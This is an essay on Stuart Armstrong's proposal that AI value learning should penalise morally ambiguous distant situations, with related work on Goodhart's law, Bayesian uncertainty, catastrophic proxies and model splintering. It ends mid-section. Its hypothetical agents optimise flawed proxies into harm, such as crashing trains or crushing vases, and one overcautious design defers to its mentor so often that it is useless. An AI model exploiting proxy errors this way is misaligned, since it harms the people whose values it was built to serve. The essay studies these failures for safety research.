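# Stuart Armstrong's rule that ambiguous distant situations should be avoided by default

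## What Armstrong proposed and why

Stuart Armstrong is a mathematician by training who in 2019 worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, mostly on how to define goals for artificial intelligence. That spring he published a short post, *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations*, on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI safety. The post proposed a rule for working out what a person wants. Some situations are so strange that one of the person's strong preferences no longer has a clear meaning in them. Armstrong proposed treating such situations as undesirable by default, though other considerations can outweigh this. The post was online by 31 May 2019, when a comment linked to it, and the Alignment Newsletter's *Why we should focus on robustness in AI safety* listed it on 5 June under "Reward learning theory".

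Armstrong was still working on the underlying problem in 2022. In the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he asked how an AI could sensibly extend a concept such as "mass" or "hot dog" to circumstances unlike those in which it learned the concept. His 2019 rule is more modest and covers what to do when nobody knows how to extend the concept.

### Utility functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

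A utility function gives each outcome a score, with higher scores for better outcomes. An agent that maximises this function picks the action with the highest expected score. Nobody has written down such a function for human values, so in practice an AI pursues a proxy, a measurable or learned stand-in for what people value. Goodhart's law is the tendency of a proxy to stop tracking its target once an agent strongly optimises the proxy.

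Writers on AI safety commonly distinguish four variants of the law:

- Regressional: the proxy is the target plus some error, so choosing the highest score also selects for error in the upward direction.
- Extremal: optimisation reaches conditions in which the usual correlation between proxy and target no longer holds.
- Causal: the agent raises the proxy by a route that has no effect on the target.
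- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy.

Armstrong's post doesn't mention Goodhart's law or proxies. A commenter's argument about overestimated outcomes is close to the law's regressional variant. Armstrong made the connection himself in later work, including a July 2021 post with Goodhart in its title. The extremal variant is perhaps closest to his rule, since both concern regularities that hold in ordinary conditions and fail outside them.

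### Preference synthesis

The rule was part of a larger project in which Armstrong wanted a procedure to collect one person's partial and conflicting preferences at one moment and combine them into a single utility function. He published the plan as Research Agenda v0.9 on 17 June 2019 and explained it in September in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019).

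Armstrong had co-written a paper proving that an observer cannot infer both a person's preferences and their degree of rationality from behaviour alone. Inferring either requires an assumption about the other. So he looked for preferences in the small mental models people use to think. For example, someone planning a trip to the cinema pictures themselves watching the film with a friend or without one, and judges one version better. Armstrong calls this a partial preference. The judgement is real, but the model behind it leaves out nearly all of the world.

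By default, the procedure weights preferences about the world, puts them on a common scale and adds them up. Meta-preferences, which are preferences about one's own preferences or about how to extend them, can then change the weights. Armstrong described human values as contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined, and thought the first three relatively easy to deal with. Underdefinition is harder because people have never considered most of the situations they might meet. His everyday example is an elected leader who starts to behave in authoritarian ways. Citizens may be sure that they should resist tyranny and equally sure that they should put up with a bad government until the next election, but this government has features of both.

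Armstrong's procedure has to return an answer even when a person's own preferences don't determine one, so he included defaults for those cases. One of them is the rule that ambiguous distant situations should be avoided.

### Moral distance and the web of connotations

Armstrong measures a situation's distance by how differently moral concepts apply to it, whatever its date or technology. By this measure, ancient China is further from us than *Star Wars* is, and he adds that the same is true for modern Chinese people. In the interview he called the world of *Star Trek* "exactly the human world". Its writers were addressing a present-day audience, and its characters make decisions in terms that audience already knows.

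In distant situations, a concept loses its web of connotations, the features that normally occur together and give it its meaning. Armstrong's plainest example is a cinema. He expects it to go dark and have a projector, and he doesn't expect to find it in the open Sahara under the sun with no seats, sound or projection. He has no exact definition of a cinema, and he doesn't need one in ordinary life because the features occur together. Preferences phrased in such concepts also depend on the features occurring together.

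Suppose somebody creates a race of willing slaves. Actual slavery is almost always involuntary and rests on coercion, so willing slaves would break the usual pattern. Armstrong made the case harsher in the interview, where the slaves want very strongly to be slaves but do not particularly enjoy it. That breaks a second pattern, since what people want and what they enjoy do not usually differ so much. A person who hates slavery would now have to say which part of it they hated, and may never have had a view on that. The breakdown is only partial, though, because the same person is still quite clear that they do not want to be a slave themselves.

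The second example comes from Douglas Adams's comic science fiction, in which a cow-like animal that wants to be eaten recommends its own liver to the diners. Arthur thinks eating it would be heartless, but Zaphod replies that it is better than eating an animal that objects.

### Acting in such a situation and choosing to enter it

Armstrong separates the question of what to do once such a situation exists from the question of whether to create it. For someone already in the situation, the immediate choice is often easy. There is no point in freeing slaves who want to serve, and no advantage in eating an unwilling animal when a willing one is available. For the longer term, Armstrong leaves open whether one should forcibly change the slaves' preferences so that they stop wanting servitude, and whether it matters if a more manipulative path reaches the same result without force. As for whether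 to create the situation at all, he judges that, prima facie, robots without consciousness are better than conscious willing slaves, and vat-grown meat is better than conscious willing livestock.

Both examples are easy cases for the rule because the alternative provides the same labour or the same food without creating a being about whom people's moral intuitions conflict. Where no such substitute exists, following the rule means giving up some benefit, and the examples don't show how much is worth giving up.

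One commenter tested the distinction with a wizard who brainwashes an existing person into becoming a willing slave. The commenter thought most people would approve of restoring that victim's desire for freedom, so anyone who treats a created race differently needs to explain why. Someone replied that the victim once had preferences about their future self, and that restoring them partly satisfies those preferences. The commenter answered that people also have preferences about their descendants and about other sentient beings, and asked why these deserve less respect. This is a fair question about how to treat the slaves once they exist, but it barely weakens the rule, because preferences about other beings are also a reason not to create the race. Armstrong took that position elsewhere in the discussion, saying that we might not want to change such beings but could still prefer that they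 had never existed.

### Axiom A

Armstrong draws the rule of thumb "don't go there" from these cases and states it as an axiom, which he labels A. When the web of connotations of a strong preference falls apart, the situation gets a default penalty, meaning that one should treat it, "initially at least", as bad and worth avoiding.

A penalty on the situation itself is useful even for someone who already hates slavery, because it does not shrink when that person's objection to a slave race weakens. Preferences normally weaken as their webs unravel, because some of the connotations that gave them force have disappeared or even reversed. Armstrong does not work through how this affects a procedure that adds up weighted preferences, but the danger is easy to reconstruct. Comfort and cheap labour have not changed in meaning, so the benefits of the slaves' work count in full. With coercion gone,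 the objection to slavery counts for a fraction of its old weight. The slave world could then score above ordinary life without the person ever having approved of it.

Armstrong gave a further reason in the interview. He said that where preferences are not well defined, a large loss seems more likely than a large gain. He offered this as a judgement and did not derive it.

Armstrong acknowledges that the person whose values the procedure is assembling may not share this caution, and that the penalty overrides that person's preferences to some extent. He classes the penalty among the "global meta-preferences", which are standards for the outcome of the synthesis as a whole. The agenda separates the designers' global meta-preferences from the human subject's, and a penalty the subject does not share has to come from the designers.

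The "initially at least" clause limits the imposition, because the penalty decides the matter only where the person's other preferences and meta-preferences do not apply. Armstrong's examples are sexuality, where he thinks the old standard web of connotations has already broken down, and gender, where it is breaking down now. Axiom A alone would have required someone from an earlier generation to rate the present lower. But that person could also have had a meta-preference for respecting their own reflection on such matters, and on reflection they might have accepted the change. Armstrong reports strong meta-preferences in favour of some future changes to the human condition that would worry him at first. For people who lack such meta-preferences, the penalty applies in full, and he accepts that it adds an explicit status quo bias.

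Armstrong defends that bias as prudence in defining a person's values, which is the stage Axiom A governs. The axiom does not ban risky action in general, and the time for recklessness, if there is one, is when an agent implements the values. Someone who cares greatly about space exploration could support a dangerous expedition without violating the axiom, because danger to life is a familiar moral idea. Caution at the definition stage fits the purpose of the project. Armstrong chose utility functions partly because other goal structures tend to drift, and he wanted something that would not change further. An error in the definition would therefore persist through everything an AI did afterwards.

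Armstrong told a commenter that he was after the values of a specific human at a specific time, rather than "human values" in general. He treated whose values should count and how much change to allow later as separate questions that would become easier once the synthesis worked.

### Ambiguity without distance, and distance without ambiguity

Armstrong had already sketched the idea in a companion post of 29 March 2019, one of several that refer back to *Partial preferences and models*. There he asked what counts as a person's preference about a situation they are not in. In his example, X is not poor and believes that if they became poor, they would put saving before consumption. In fact, they would put consumption first. X may also believe that they would ask their personal accountant for advice, but Armstrong discards this belief as a factual mistake about being poor.

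Neither of the other two judgements is a safe guide. X does not have the preferences a poor X would have, and may never have them. Those preferences would also depend on how X became poor, since medical bankruptcy, alcoholism and a dubious investment could each leave X wanting different things. An AI that aimed to satisfy them could therefore influence its own target by choosing how X became poor. Using X's present opinion avoids this problem, but that opinion will be wrong by the time it applies, and X may end up railing against their past preferences.

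Armstrong hoped that the synthesis would reach an acceptable outcome whichever judgement it favoured. He suggested that an ambiguous result, meaning one where the person's existing preferences can be extended in several conflicting ways, might be a reason to avoid the situation entirely. His example is a very lossy upload: a copy of a human mind, running on a computer, that seems pretty similar to the original but is not identical. Armstrong thought it might be best to avoid this situation because human flourishing might have vanished altogether, rather than try to settle whether human preferences still apply to such copies. The case for caution is stronger here than with the willing slaves because human flourishing could be lost completely.

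The rule does not apply to every futuristic world. In the same post, Armstrong describes a world with spaceships, uploads and present-day morality as "today's world - with lasers!" and does not regard it as morally ambiguous. Uploads therefore appear in both his ambiguous and unambiguous examples. Presumably an accurate copy leaves the concept of a person intact and a lossy one does not, so the presence of uploads alone does not determine whether a situation is ambiguous.

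Research Agenda v0.9 gives the rule in a few sentences, in the part on collecting partial preferences. The procedure relies on short hypothetical questions, some of them about extreme situations, such as heaven and hell or what to do if plants were conscious. Armstrong recommends giving the answers to these questions less weight, because the situations are unfamiliar and the usual connotations may no longer hold. A conscious plant, for example, might not be a plant in the sense people understand. He also suggests giving ambiguous extreme situations "a slight intrinsic negative". Lower weights alone would leave the conscious-plant world near neutral, and the extra negative moves it below neutral.

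The strength of the remedy varies across these texts, from avoiding a situation entirely in March, to an automatic penalty in the main post, to a slight negative in June. Armstrong never specifies how large the penalty should be. He also offers an alternative to avoidance when a concept fails. People who want "natural" products often have "healthy", "traditional" and "non-polluting" in mind, and in the agenda he proposes keeping those preferences, which extend better to unfamiliar environments than "natural" does.

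### A worked example

Armstrong tried out the arithmetic in *Toy model piece #3*, published on 26 August 2019. Each world in this model has 0 to 100 smiling people and either art or chocolate, so there are 202 possible worlds. If the AI does nothing, the world will have 45 smiling people and art. The 11 worlds with art and 40 to 50 smiling people count as close, and the other 191 count as distant.

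The first partial preference is that, among close worlds, more smiles are better. After normalisation, which brings different preferences to a comparable scale, a close world with n smiling people scores n/5 − 9. The preference does not cover distant worlds, and they all score 0. Oddly, this ranks a world of art in which nobody smiles above the close world with 44 smiling people, which scores −0.2.

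To correct this, Armstrong adds a second function that depends only on closeness. It gives 1 to every close world and −11/191, or about −0.06, to every distant one.

| World | Score for smiles | Score for closeness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art, 50 smiling | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Art, 45 smiling (default) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Art, 40 smiling | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Any distant world | 0 | −0.06 | −0.06 |

Every close world now ranks above every distant one, though Armstrong calls it "a close-run thing". Multiplying the closeness scores by a weight preserves this ordering only if the weight is above 191/202, or about 0.95. The penalty therefore needs nearly its full strength to offset a single ordinary preference, and several preferences against the same close world could outweigh it. Armstrong concludes that penalising distant worlds takes some care and may need a different standard of normalisation, because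 the penalty is a "meta-tool" of the synthesis method rather than one of our preferences.

The model does not show how an agent would recognize an ambiguous situation, which is the harder half of the rule. Armstrong set the boundaries at 40 and 50 by hand. A world with art and 51 smiling people doesn't strain any moral concept, yet the model ranks it below the world with 40. To apply axiom A as he stated it, an agent would have to notice when the parts of a web of connotations no longer occur together, and counting smiles doesn't help it do that.

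## Whether caution already follows from uncertainty about values

Axiom A may be unnecessary. A commenter on *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* called it "more of a theorem than an axiom", meaning that an agent that reasoned properly about its own errors would avoid such situations without a separate rule.

The commenter argued that an agent in doubt about a situation's value should guess low, because overrating a situation is worse than underrating it. A good maximiser brings about whatever situation it rates highest. If it badly overrates one of the many situations it considers, it will choose that one and get an outcome that may be no better than a random one. If it badly underrates a good situation, it misses an opportunity but still gets something else that it rated highly. The commenter added that if the agent tracks a full probability distribution instead of a single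 best guess, axiom A "dissolves like the Fermi paradox".

The comparison is with *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018), which examines why the universe looks lifeless when standard calculations predict many civilisations. Those calculations multiply single best guesses for quantities that are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Using the full ranges instead gives a substantial chance that we are alone, so the apparent lack of life is no longer surprising. On the commenter's view, the need for a special penalty likewise comes from treating an uncertain estimate of value as if it were exact.

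A respondent called this an "interesting take" and promised to consider it more. When asked four years later whether they agreed, they answered, "I believe I do."

Before he proposed the axiom, Armstrong (2019) explored a similar idea in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, which describes a robot that crosses a grid to reach a flag. The robot loses a point for each turn it takes and 100 points for running over a baby. With only those instructions, it steers round the baby and crushes some vases, which people also valued. Armstrong proposed that the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people care about. Suppose people value about one in six unfamiliar objects, at 10 points each. A route that loses nine points for time and runs over two such objects then has an expected loss of 9 + 10 × 2/6, or about 12.3 points. If the robot notices that people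 keep underestimating how many objects they value, it can raise the proportion to one in three. The expected loss for the same route is then about 15.7 points, and the robot becomes more careful, preferring a route that puts only one object at risk, even though it has no rule about vases.

### A thousand distant options

A calculation shows how much an accurate account of uncertainty can achieve. Suppose an agent has a familiar option that it knows is worth 10, and a thousand distant options whose true values average 0 with a standard deviation of 2. The agent can only estimate the distant values, and its errors have a standard deviation of 10.

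The highest of the thousand estimates will be about 33. Nearly all of that is luck, because the errors vary much more than the values. To correct for this, the agent needs a prior, which is its belief, before it looks at any particular option, about how the true values vary. With the correct prior, it multiplies each estimate by 2²/(2² + 10²), or about 0.04, which reduces 33 to about 1.3. If it wrongly believes that the true values have a standard deviation of 10, it multiplies by one half instead.

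| How the agent values the best-looking distant option | Value assigned | Its choice | Average true value of that choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw estimate | 33 | Distant | 1.3 |
| Estimate corrected with the right prior | 1.3 | Familiar | 10 |
| Estimate corrected with the wrong prior | 16.5 | Distant | 1.3 |

With the right prior, the agent avoids the distant options without needing a penalty. This supports the commenter, but unlike axiom A, the correction pulls every estimate towards the average, so a distant option estimated at −30 rises to about −1.2. The agent chooses the familiar option because it is worth 10 and distant options average 0. If distant options averaged 12, the same reasoning would lead the agent to prefer them. Deriving axiom A therefore requires a further premise, that ambiguous distant situations are worse on average than familiar ones. Armstrong's judgement that large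 losses are more likely than large gains in such situations is close to that premise.

The wrong prior is the more serious difficulty. In this example the agent has some room for error, because it typically chooses the familiar option as long as it puts the standard deviation of the true values below about 6.6. With a million distant options instead of a thousand, the limit falls to about 5, so an agent that searches more options needs a more accurate prior.

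The agent can discover its mistake if it knows the size of its errors, because its wrong prior predicts estimates with a standard deviation of about 14 and it would observe about 10. If it doesn't know the size of its errors, the estimates alone won't reveal the mistake, because small differences in value with large errors produce the same pattern as large differences with small errors. To tell these apart, the agent would have to compare some estimates with how the options turned out, and no record of outcomes exists for morally distant situations.

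### A mixture of flawed candidates

Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, once claimed that Bayesian reasoning defeats the regressional variant of Goodhart's law. He withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (Demski 2019), a reply to Armstrong's robot post. He argued there that Bayesian reasoning doesn't fully defeat even that variant, let alone the others.

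Demski's first argument is informal. Suppose an agent does not know which utility function is right, so it maximises a Bayesian mixture, which is an average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. If every candidate is a somewhat inaccurate proxy, so is the average. It may withstand more optimisation than any single candidate, but he saw no reason why it should withstand an unlimited amount. The mixture encourages the agent to hedge, but only weakly, because a moderate gain on many candidates can still outweigh a terrible result on one.

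Demski then considered whether the agent's probabilities would be calibrated, meaning that nobody could improve its estimates by systematically shifting them up or down. Bayesian reasoning guarantees calibration if the prior is correct. Many of its guarantees also hold under a weaker assumption called realizability, which requires at least one of the agent's hypotheses to be exactly true. Demski doubted that an agent could count on either assumption, because the world is far more complicated than any set of hypotheses that a small part of it can hold. He also doubted that human preferences have a single true utility function that the hypotheses could include. Learning methods that aim directly at calibration do better because they correct recurring errors, but they give little protection in the extreme cases that axiom A is meant for, which the agent has rarely or never met.

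Even if the true utility function is among the candidates, it may have no influence on what the agent chooses. Suppose every candidate scores outcomes from 0 to 1 and the true one has a weight of 0.4. An outcome that is perfect by the true function and worthless by all the others gets a weighted average of 0.4. An outcome that is worthless by the true function and perfect by the others gets 0.6, so the agent picks it. Demski concluded that only a weight above one half guarantees the true function any influence. Even at a weight of 0.6, the agent may choose an outcome that the true function scores at only a third when a perfect one is available.

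A comment under the post makes the same point with an AI that gives equal probability to two goals, making paperclips and making staples. The AI might look for an object that serves as both. But if that object takes more than twice as much material as a paperclip or staple, the AI expects a higher score from gambling on a single goal.

Armstrong replied that the one-half threshold holds only if the true utility function rises roughly in proportion to the resources devoted to it. Human values probably don't behave like that, because losing a key ingredient completely would be much worse than having less of it. Suppose a tenth of the resources brings the true function to 0.9, while the other candidates rise in proportion to whatever is left. If the true function has a weight of 0.4, giving it nothing scores 0.6, and giving it a tenth of the resources scores 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.9, or 0.9, so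 the agent protects it even though its weight is below one half.

This answer works well where a compromise that sacrifices little exists and the designers have told the agent about the steep loss. Demski agreed that such information would reduce the problem, but was unsure whether it could remove it. He was more interested in a different safeguard, which is that candidates people derive from the same evidence should agree about a great deal, making it hard to satisfy some of them while completely failing others. He suspected that this wasn't quite enough either. For axiom A, this safeguard is probably weakest in unfamiliar situations, where it matters most, because candidates fitted to familiar situations have the least reason to agree there.

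Armstrong also responded to the worry about realizability, that the correct utility function might not be among the candidates. He defined the correct function as whatever his synthesis procedure produced, so a large enough set of candidates would include it by definition. This keeps the mathematics sound but somewhat weakens the argument that caution follows as a theorem from uncertainty about values. If the procedure defines the person's values, then a penalty inside the procedure is part of the definition, and the agent cannot derive it by estimating those values more carefully.

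### A missing variable and a single wrong score

Two years later, in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong still defended Bayesian averaging, including against the more cautious method of maximising the lowest score that any candidate gives. But he conceded that Goodhart problems will always remain if the candidates leave out a key variable. For example, if an AI's objective mentions only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two will make it care about happiness, even if the AI is uncertain how to weigh them.

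The computer scientist Stuart Russell had explained that leaving variables out of an objective is dangerous because an optimiser will often push them to extreme values to free resources for the variables that are included. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophy paper forthcoming in 2026, gives a small example with two goods, happiness x and beauty y. True value is x + y, neither good can fall below 0, and limited resources require 2ˣ + 2ʸ to be at most 20. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends with no beauty and a true value of about 4.25. This is a loss if it started with 3 of each good, for a true value of 6, but a slight gain if it started with 2 of each, for a true value of 4. Whether omitting a variable does harm therefore depends on how good things were at the start and on how low the neglected variable can go.

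An AI is likely to miss variables when it learns strong preferences of the kind Armstrong had in mind. An AI that learned people's objection to slavery as a dislike of coercion would be right about every case it had seen. It would have no objection to willing slaves, and no uncertainty to make it hesitate.

A complete list of variables would not be enough. In his 2021 post, Armstrong distinguishes variables that are good to have more of from those that are necessary for anything else to matter (such as the existence of conscious minds) and those that become disastrous below some level. An AI that mistakes a necessary variable for a merely good one might trade it away entirely. He thinks errors in the relative weights usually do much less damage.

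Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, worked out how small an error can be and still allow catastrophe. In their simplest model, the world has a finite number of possible states, and people score each state from 0 to 1. After training, the agent's scores differ from the human ones in at most a fixed fraction of states. The agent's scores serve as a proxy for human value, and the proxy is catastrophic if optimising it with ever greater power drives human value to its lowest possible level. If people rate no state as perfect and don't rate all states alike, one wrong score is enough, because the agent can copy every human score except that of the worst state, which it rates at 1.

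In their example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction, with a train approaching each. People want both trains to go straight. A needless turn causes delay, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Outcome | Human score | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

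The agent is right about three of the four outcomes but causes the crash. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so an agent could be right about 99.9 per cent of them and still have a catastrophic goal.

If people do rate some states as perfect, a catastrophic proxy generally has to be wrong about each of those states as well, which makes it easier to rule out. This advantage is absent from the main result, which concerns worlds that vary continuously. There, a catastrophic proxy can pass any test, however strict, that permits some disagreement with some probability. The proof constructs such a proxy by adding a spike to the human scores at the worst state, so thin that the test will almost never sample it. In a third model, the agent values every attribute that people value and errs only in how it trades them off. Total catastrophe is rarer in this model, but a restaurant agent that values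 both the number of meals and customer satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction completely.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not how often training would produce one. Cross and colleagues call the proxy with the spike unnatural, and expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned. The theorem argument survives because it is about averages. An agent whose prior gave such spikes their proper probability would discount a suspiciously high score. The results rule out relying on a close overall match between human and learned values as a guarantee.

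Axiom A would not provide the guarantee either. A penalty of slightly more than 0.1 on the crash would make the agent send both trains straight on, but the axiom gives no reason to impose one, because a train crash is clearly bad and our moral concepts apply to it without ambiguity. The axiom covers only errors about morally strange situations, and an optimiser can also exploit errors about ordinary ones.

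### When no fact settles the question

Every argument so far for deriving caution from uncertainty relies on the assumption that the distant option has a true value, which the agent might overestimate. That assumption is doubtful for some of Armstrong's cases, because people may have no settled view for an AI to discover. In the discussion under his robot post, Armstrong called this fuzziness and said that complete knowledge of the universe, logic and human brains would not resolve it.

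Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written on AI safety for many years, objected that an AI which stayed fuzzy forever might waste astronomical resources on values that people might have had but don't. Armstrong accepted some loss to avoid a worse failure, especially since he thought that extra resources add less and less to what people value. Dai's objection is persuasive if people have real values that the AI is failing to find. But if the ambiguous cases have no right answer, the AI isn't missing one, and somebody has to choose how to extend people's values to those cases.

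In *Indeterminate Oughts*, the philosopher Robert Williams (2017) uses a story about a promise to distinguish uncertainty from indeterminacy. You may have promised at a party to vote for Mary, but you now think Fred has better policies. If you can't remember what you said, you are uncertain, and a witness could help. Suppose instead that you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous and you were neither clearly sober enough to make a promise nor clearly too drunk. Then you know all the relevant facts and they don't determine whether you promised, so looking for more evidence seems out of place.

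Some philosophers hold that a hidden fact exists even here. Timothy Williamson argues that vague words have sharp boundaries that we cannot know. If so, an agent could put a probability on having promised and calculate as usual. Suppose a situation is worth 1 if some vague description fits it and 0 otherwise. An agent that thinks the two equally likely would value the situation at 0.5 and would prefer an alternative with an expected value of 0.8. On this view, the theorem argument could apply to ambiguous situations too. Williams thinks Williamson's account suits moral words badly, because communities that apply a word like "permissible" differently still seem to disagree about the same thing. He considers another account of this type more promising.

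Choices between very different goods suggest that probability may be the wrong way to represent uncertainty about values. Suppose you cannot say whether it is better to give to an arts charity or a homeless charity. If you were merely unsure which was better, and expected equal good from each, an extra penny for one of them should settle the matter. Ruth Chang observed that such a small improvement does not settle choices like this.

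For cases with no hidden fact, Williams proposes that you have to make up your mind. You may vote either way, since neither vote is definitely wrong, but your decision commits you to treating similar words the same way in future. He admits that this is uncomfortable, because you could as easily have decided the opposite, so the procedure is an unreliable way of doing right. A moral agent will avoid depending on it where possible. If you have promised someone a blue object and can bring either a blue spoon or a greenish-blue fork, you should bring the spoon.

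This reason for caution requires no prior and no overestimate, and it fits Armstrong's examples well. Vat-grown meat corresponds to the spoon and willing livestock to the fork. It also allows exceptions, because you should bring the fork if the only alternative is a red knife. But Williams criticises how the agent decides, whereas axiom A counts the situation itself as worse. His principle therefore doesn't specify the size of the penalty or how much benefit an agent should give up to stay with a clearly permissible option.

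## How an agent would detect ambiguity and how cautious it should be

An agent can follow axiom A only if it notices when the connotations in a web no longer occur together, and Armstrong's 2019 post didn't explain how it would notice this. In 2020 he called the problem model splintering and built a mathematical framework for it. Model splintering happens when an agent moves to a more detailed picture of the world, and a concept that was clear in the old picture has several possible meanings in the new one.

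### Red cubes and blue eggs

A model in this framework has features, environments and probabilities. The features are the things it can describe, such as the temperature, pressure and volume of a gas. The environments are the conditions under which it works. The probabilities link the features, so that someone who knows some of them can predict others. One model refines another if it covers all the same environments and is at least as good by some standard, such as accuracy. For example, the ideal gas law treats all gases alike. The van der Waals equations refine it by including the volume of the molecules, which makes a litre of nitrogen and a litre of oxygen different environments.

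The agent then has to extend its reward function, the rule that scores outcomes, to the refined model. In the companion post *technical model refinement formalism*, Armstrong requires the new function to give each detailed environment the same score as the old function gave its simpler counterpart. Many functions may meet this requirement, because the refined model can also contain environments that the old one never covered. If exactly one of these functions is natural, meaning roughly simple, the reward carries over; otherwise, the refinement has splintered the reward.

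Armstrong borrows an example from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. A factory handles red cubes, which are smooth and dark, and blue eggs, which are furry and glow. The AI is rewarded for the number of red objects. Learning about shape, texture and glow does no harm at first, because counting cubes, smooth objects or dark objects gives the same total as counting red ones, as does any weighted average of the four counts. But when a red, furry cube arrives, it belongs in the count of red objects and not in the count of smooth ones, and the objects seen so far give no reason to prefer either count. Willing slaves pose the same difficulty, since they have some of the usual features of slavery and lack others.

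Much depends here on what counts as "natural". An AI could also count every red object except this particular cube, and if such exceptions were allowed, any new object would splinter any reward. Armstrong rules them out because they aren't simple, but he gives no precise definition. A commenter replied that odd exceptions are sometimes right. If the factory manager keeps one cube and one egg in a display case for visitors, a sorting robot should leave those two alone. To understand why, the robot has to know about visitors, which it can't learn from a preference for simple rules.

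An agent that updates in small steps could also miss the splintering. Suppose it sees only colour, both during training and when it first moves into a wider world. The rule "count red objects" carries over without ambiguity. It does so again when the agent later learns about shape, because red objects and cubes are already separate groups in the wider world. But every red object in the training data was a cube, so the designers might have wanted the agent to count cubes. Armstrong therefore wants the agent to compare each new model directly with the situation in which it learned its reward.

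Armstrong restated the 2019 rule using an agent that starts with a model in which its reward is clear. The agent refines this model to cover general situations, where the reward will probably splinter. Within the general model, Armstrong marks out a smaller set of environments, presumably those where the reward still has one natural extension, so an agent that stayed inside the set would never have to settle the hard cases. He makes that point about willing slaves in the same work, arguing that nobody needs a moral theory of them if nobody meets or builds them.

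On this reading, the restatement is stricter than axiom A, because a boundary excludes everything beyond it, while a large enough benefit can outweigh a default penalty. For the boundary to work, the agent must also be able to keep the world inside it, which may not be possible if other people are free to invent things.

### Measuring the disagreement

In *reward splintering for ai design*, Armstrong treats detecting ambiguity as a calculation. His example is an AI that talks to people and earns a reward when they click a button marked "happy". In its training data, the people who click also smile, so the reward might depend on clicks or on smiles. The ambiguity causes no trouble until the AI meets smiling people who leave without clicking and bored people who click at random.

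The AI collects the reward functions that could explain its training data and gives more weight to those that are simple and fit well. It works out the highest score it could reach by pursuing each function separately, and takes the weighted average of those scores. It then subtracts the highest score it could reach by pursuing the weighted mixture of all the functions. The result is zero when the same course of action is best under every function, and it grows as the functions conflict more over what to do. If the result exceeds some threshold, the AI concludes that its reward has splintered.

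For example, suppose an agent must choose between non-conscious robots and conscious servants who want to serve. It gives equal weight to two accounts of what people object to in slavery, one based on consent and the other on freedom. The robots score 1.1 under both accounts. The servants score 1 under the consent account and 0 under the freedom account, plus a bonus under both for their greater output.

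With a bonus of 0.7, the best score is 1.7 under the consent candidate (servants) and 1.1 under the freedom candidate (robots), for an average of 1.4. The best score under the mixture is 1.2, so the disagreement is 0.2. The disagreement falls to 0.05 with a bonus of 1.0 and to zero with a bonus of 1.1, because the servants are then at least as good as the robots under either candidate. But the idea of willing slavery is still as confused as before. Armstrong's number measures how much the ambiguity matters to the agent's choice, which is useful for deciding when to ask a question, but axiom A would penalise the servants whatever the bonus.

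A more basic objection came from a commenter on the 2020 framework, who thought that splintering was only weakly linked to leaving the training distribution (meeting cases unlike those in training). For example, a classifier trained only on black cats and white dogs might tell them apart by colour. A white cat is well outside its training, but seeing one doesn't change the classifier's features or probabilities. Its model hasn't splintered, because it hasn't been refined. Armstrong asked why the distinction mattered, since lessons from one case might apply to the other. The commenter answered that the two problems are prevented differently, the classifier's by watching for unfamiliar surroundings and splintering by changing how the system updates its own model. They agreed that the remedies may be much the same once the agent is in trouble.

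The same commenter expected measures of uncertainty to suppress many kinds of failure, but warned against relying on them to catch every bad situation in advance. Armstrong replied that he wanted to automate the whole process of getting through such situations, including detection, which is a matter of degree. This aim is sensible for cases the agent partly recognises, but it doesn't help with the white cat, which the classifier may label a dog with high confidence.

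### When to be cautious

Even a partial detector could improve on designs whose caution depends on a fixed setting. One such design is the quantilizer, which picks at random from the best-scoring share of ordinary actions instead of taking the best one. With a tiny share it behaves like a maximiser, and with a share of 100 per cent it acts at random. Armstrong explains in *“How conservative” should the partial maximisers be?* that it is hard to choose a share between these extremes. True value might collapse as soon as the share drops below a certain level, or the share might be able to go much lower without harm and need to do so for the agent to achieve much. Nobody knows which is the case, because nobody can write down the true value.

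Such a cliff may not be visible in the scores the agent uses to rank actions, because those scores come from its proxy and the cliff is in the true value. The proxy may rise smoothly where the true value drops, without the large gap in scores that a commenter suggested should reveal the cliff.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised pessimistic agent with a similar setting. The agent considers a set of models of the world and chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. The setting is a parameter that determines how many models it considers. Cohen acknowledged that if the parameter is high enough for confidence in the agent's safety, the agent may defer to its human mentor every time and be of no use. A commenter repeated this point on the Alignment Forum, where Cohen had presented the design as michaelcohen.

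Armstrong's alternative is for the agent to act normally while its reward is clear, conservatively when the reward splinters, and very conservatively when it splinters a lot. In the slides for his talk, he likewise recommends being conservative "When models splinter". In *“Generalised” models*, he describes Goodhart problems as cases in which the equation between the measure used and the desired behaviour splinters.

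The proposal gives a reason to be cautious at one moment and not another, which a fixed setting can't do. Someone still has to choose the threshold and the strength of the response. The proposal also doesn't cover every case that Armstrong raised against the older designs. He asked what a cautious AI should do if it unexpectedly found a red button connected to nuclear weapons, when pressing it might start a launch or cancel one. A splintering detector wouldn't flag this case, because the uncertainty is about the facts and the reward is still well defined: everyone agrees which outcome is worse.

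### A robot that meets lava

The closest experimental work to this idea predates the rule. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it receives as evidence about what its designer wants, not as the definition. In the paper's example, a designer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She tests it on ground with no lava and forgets to include lava in the reward function.

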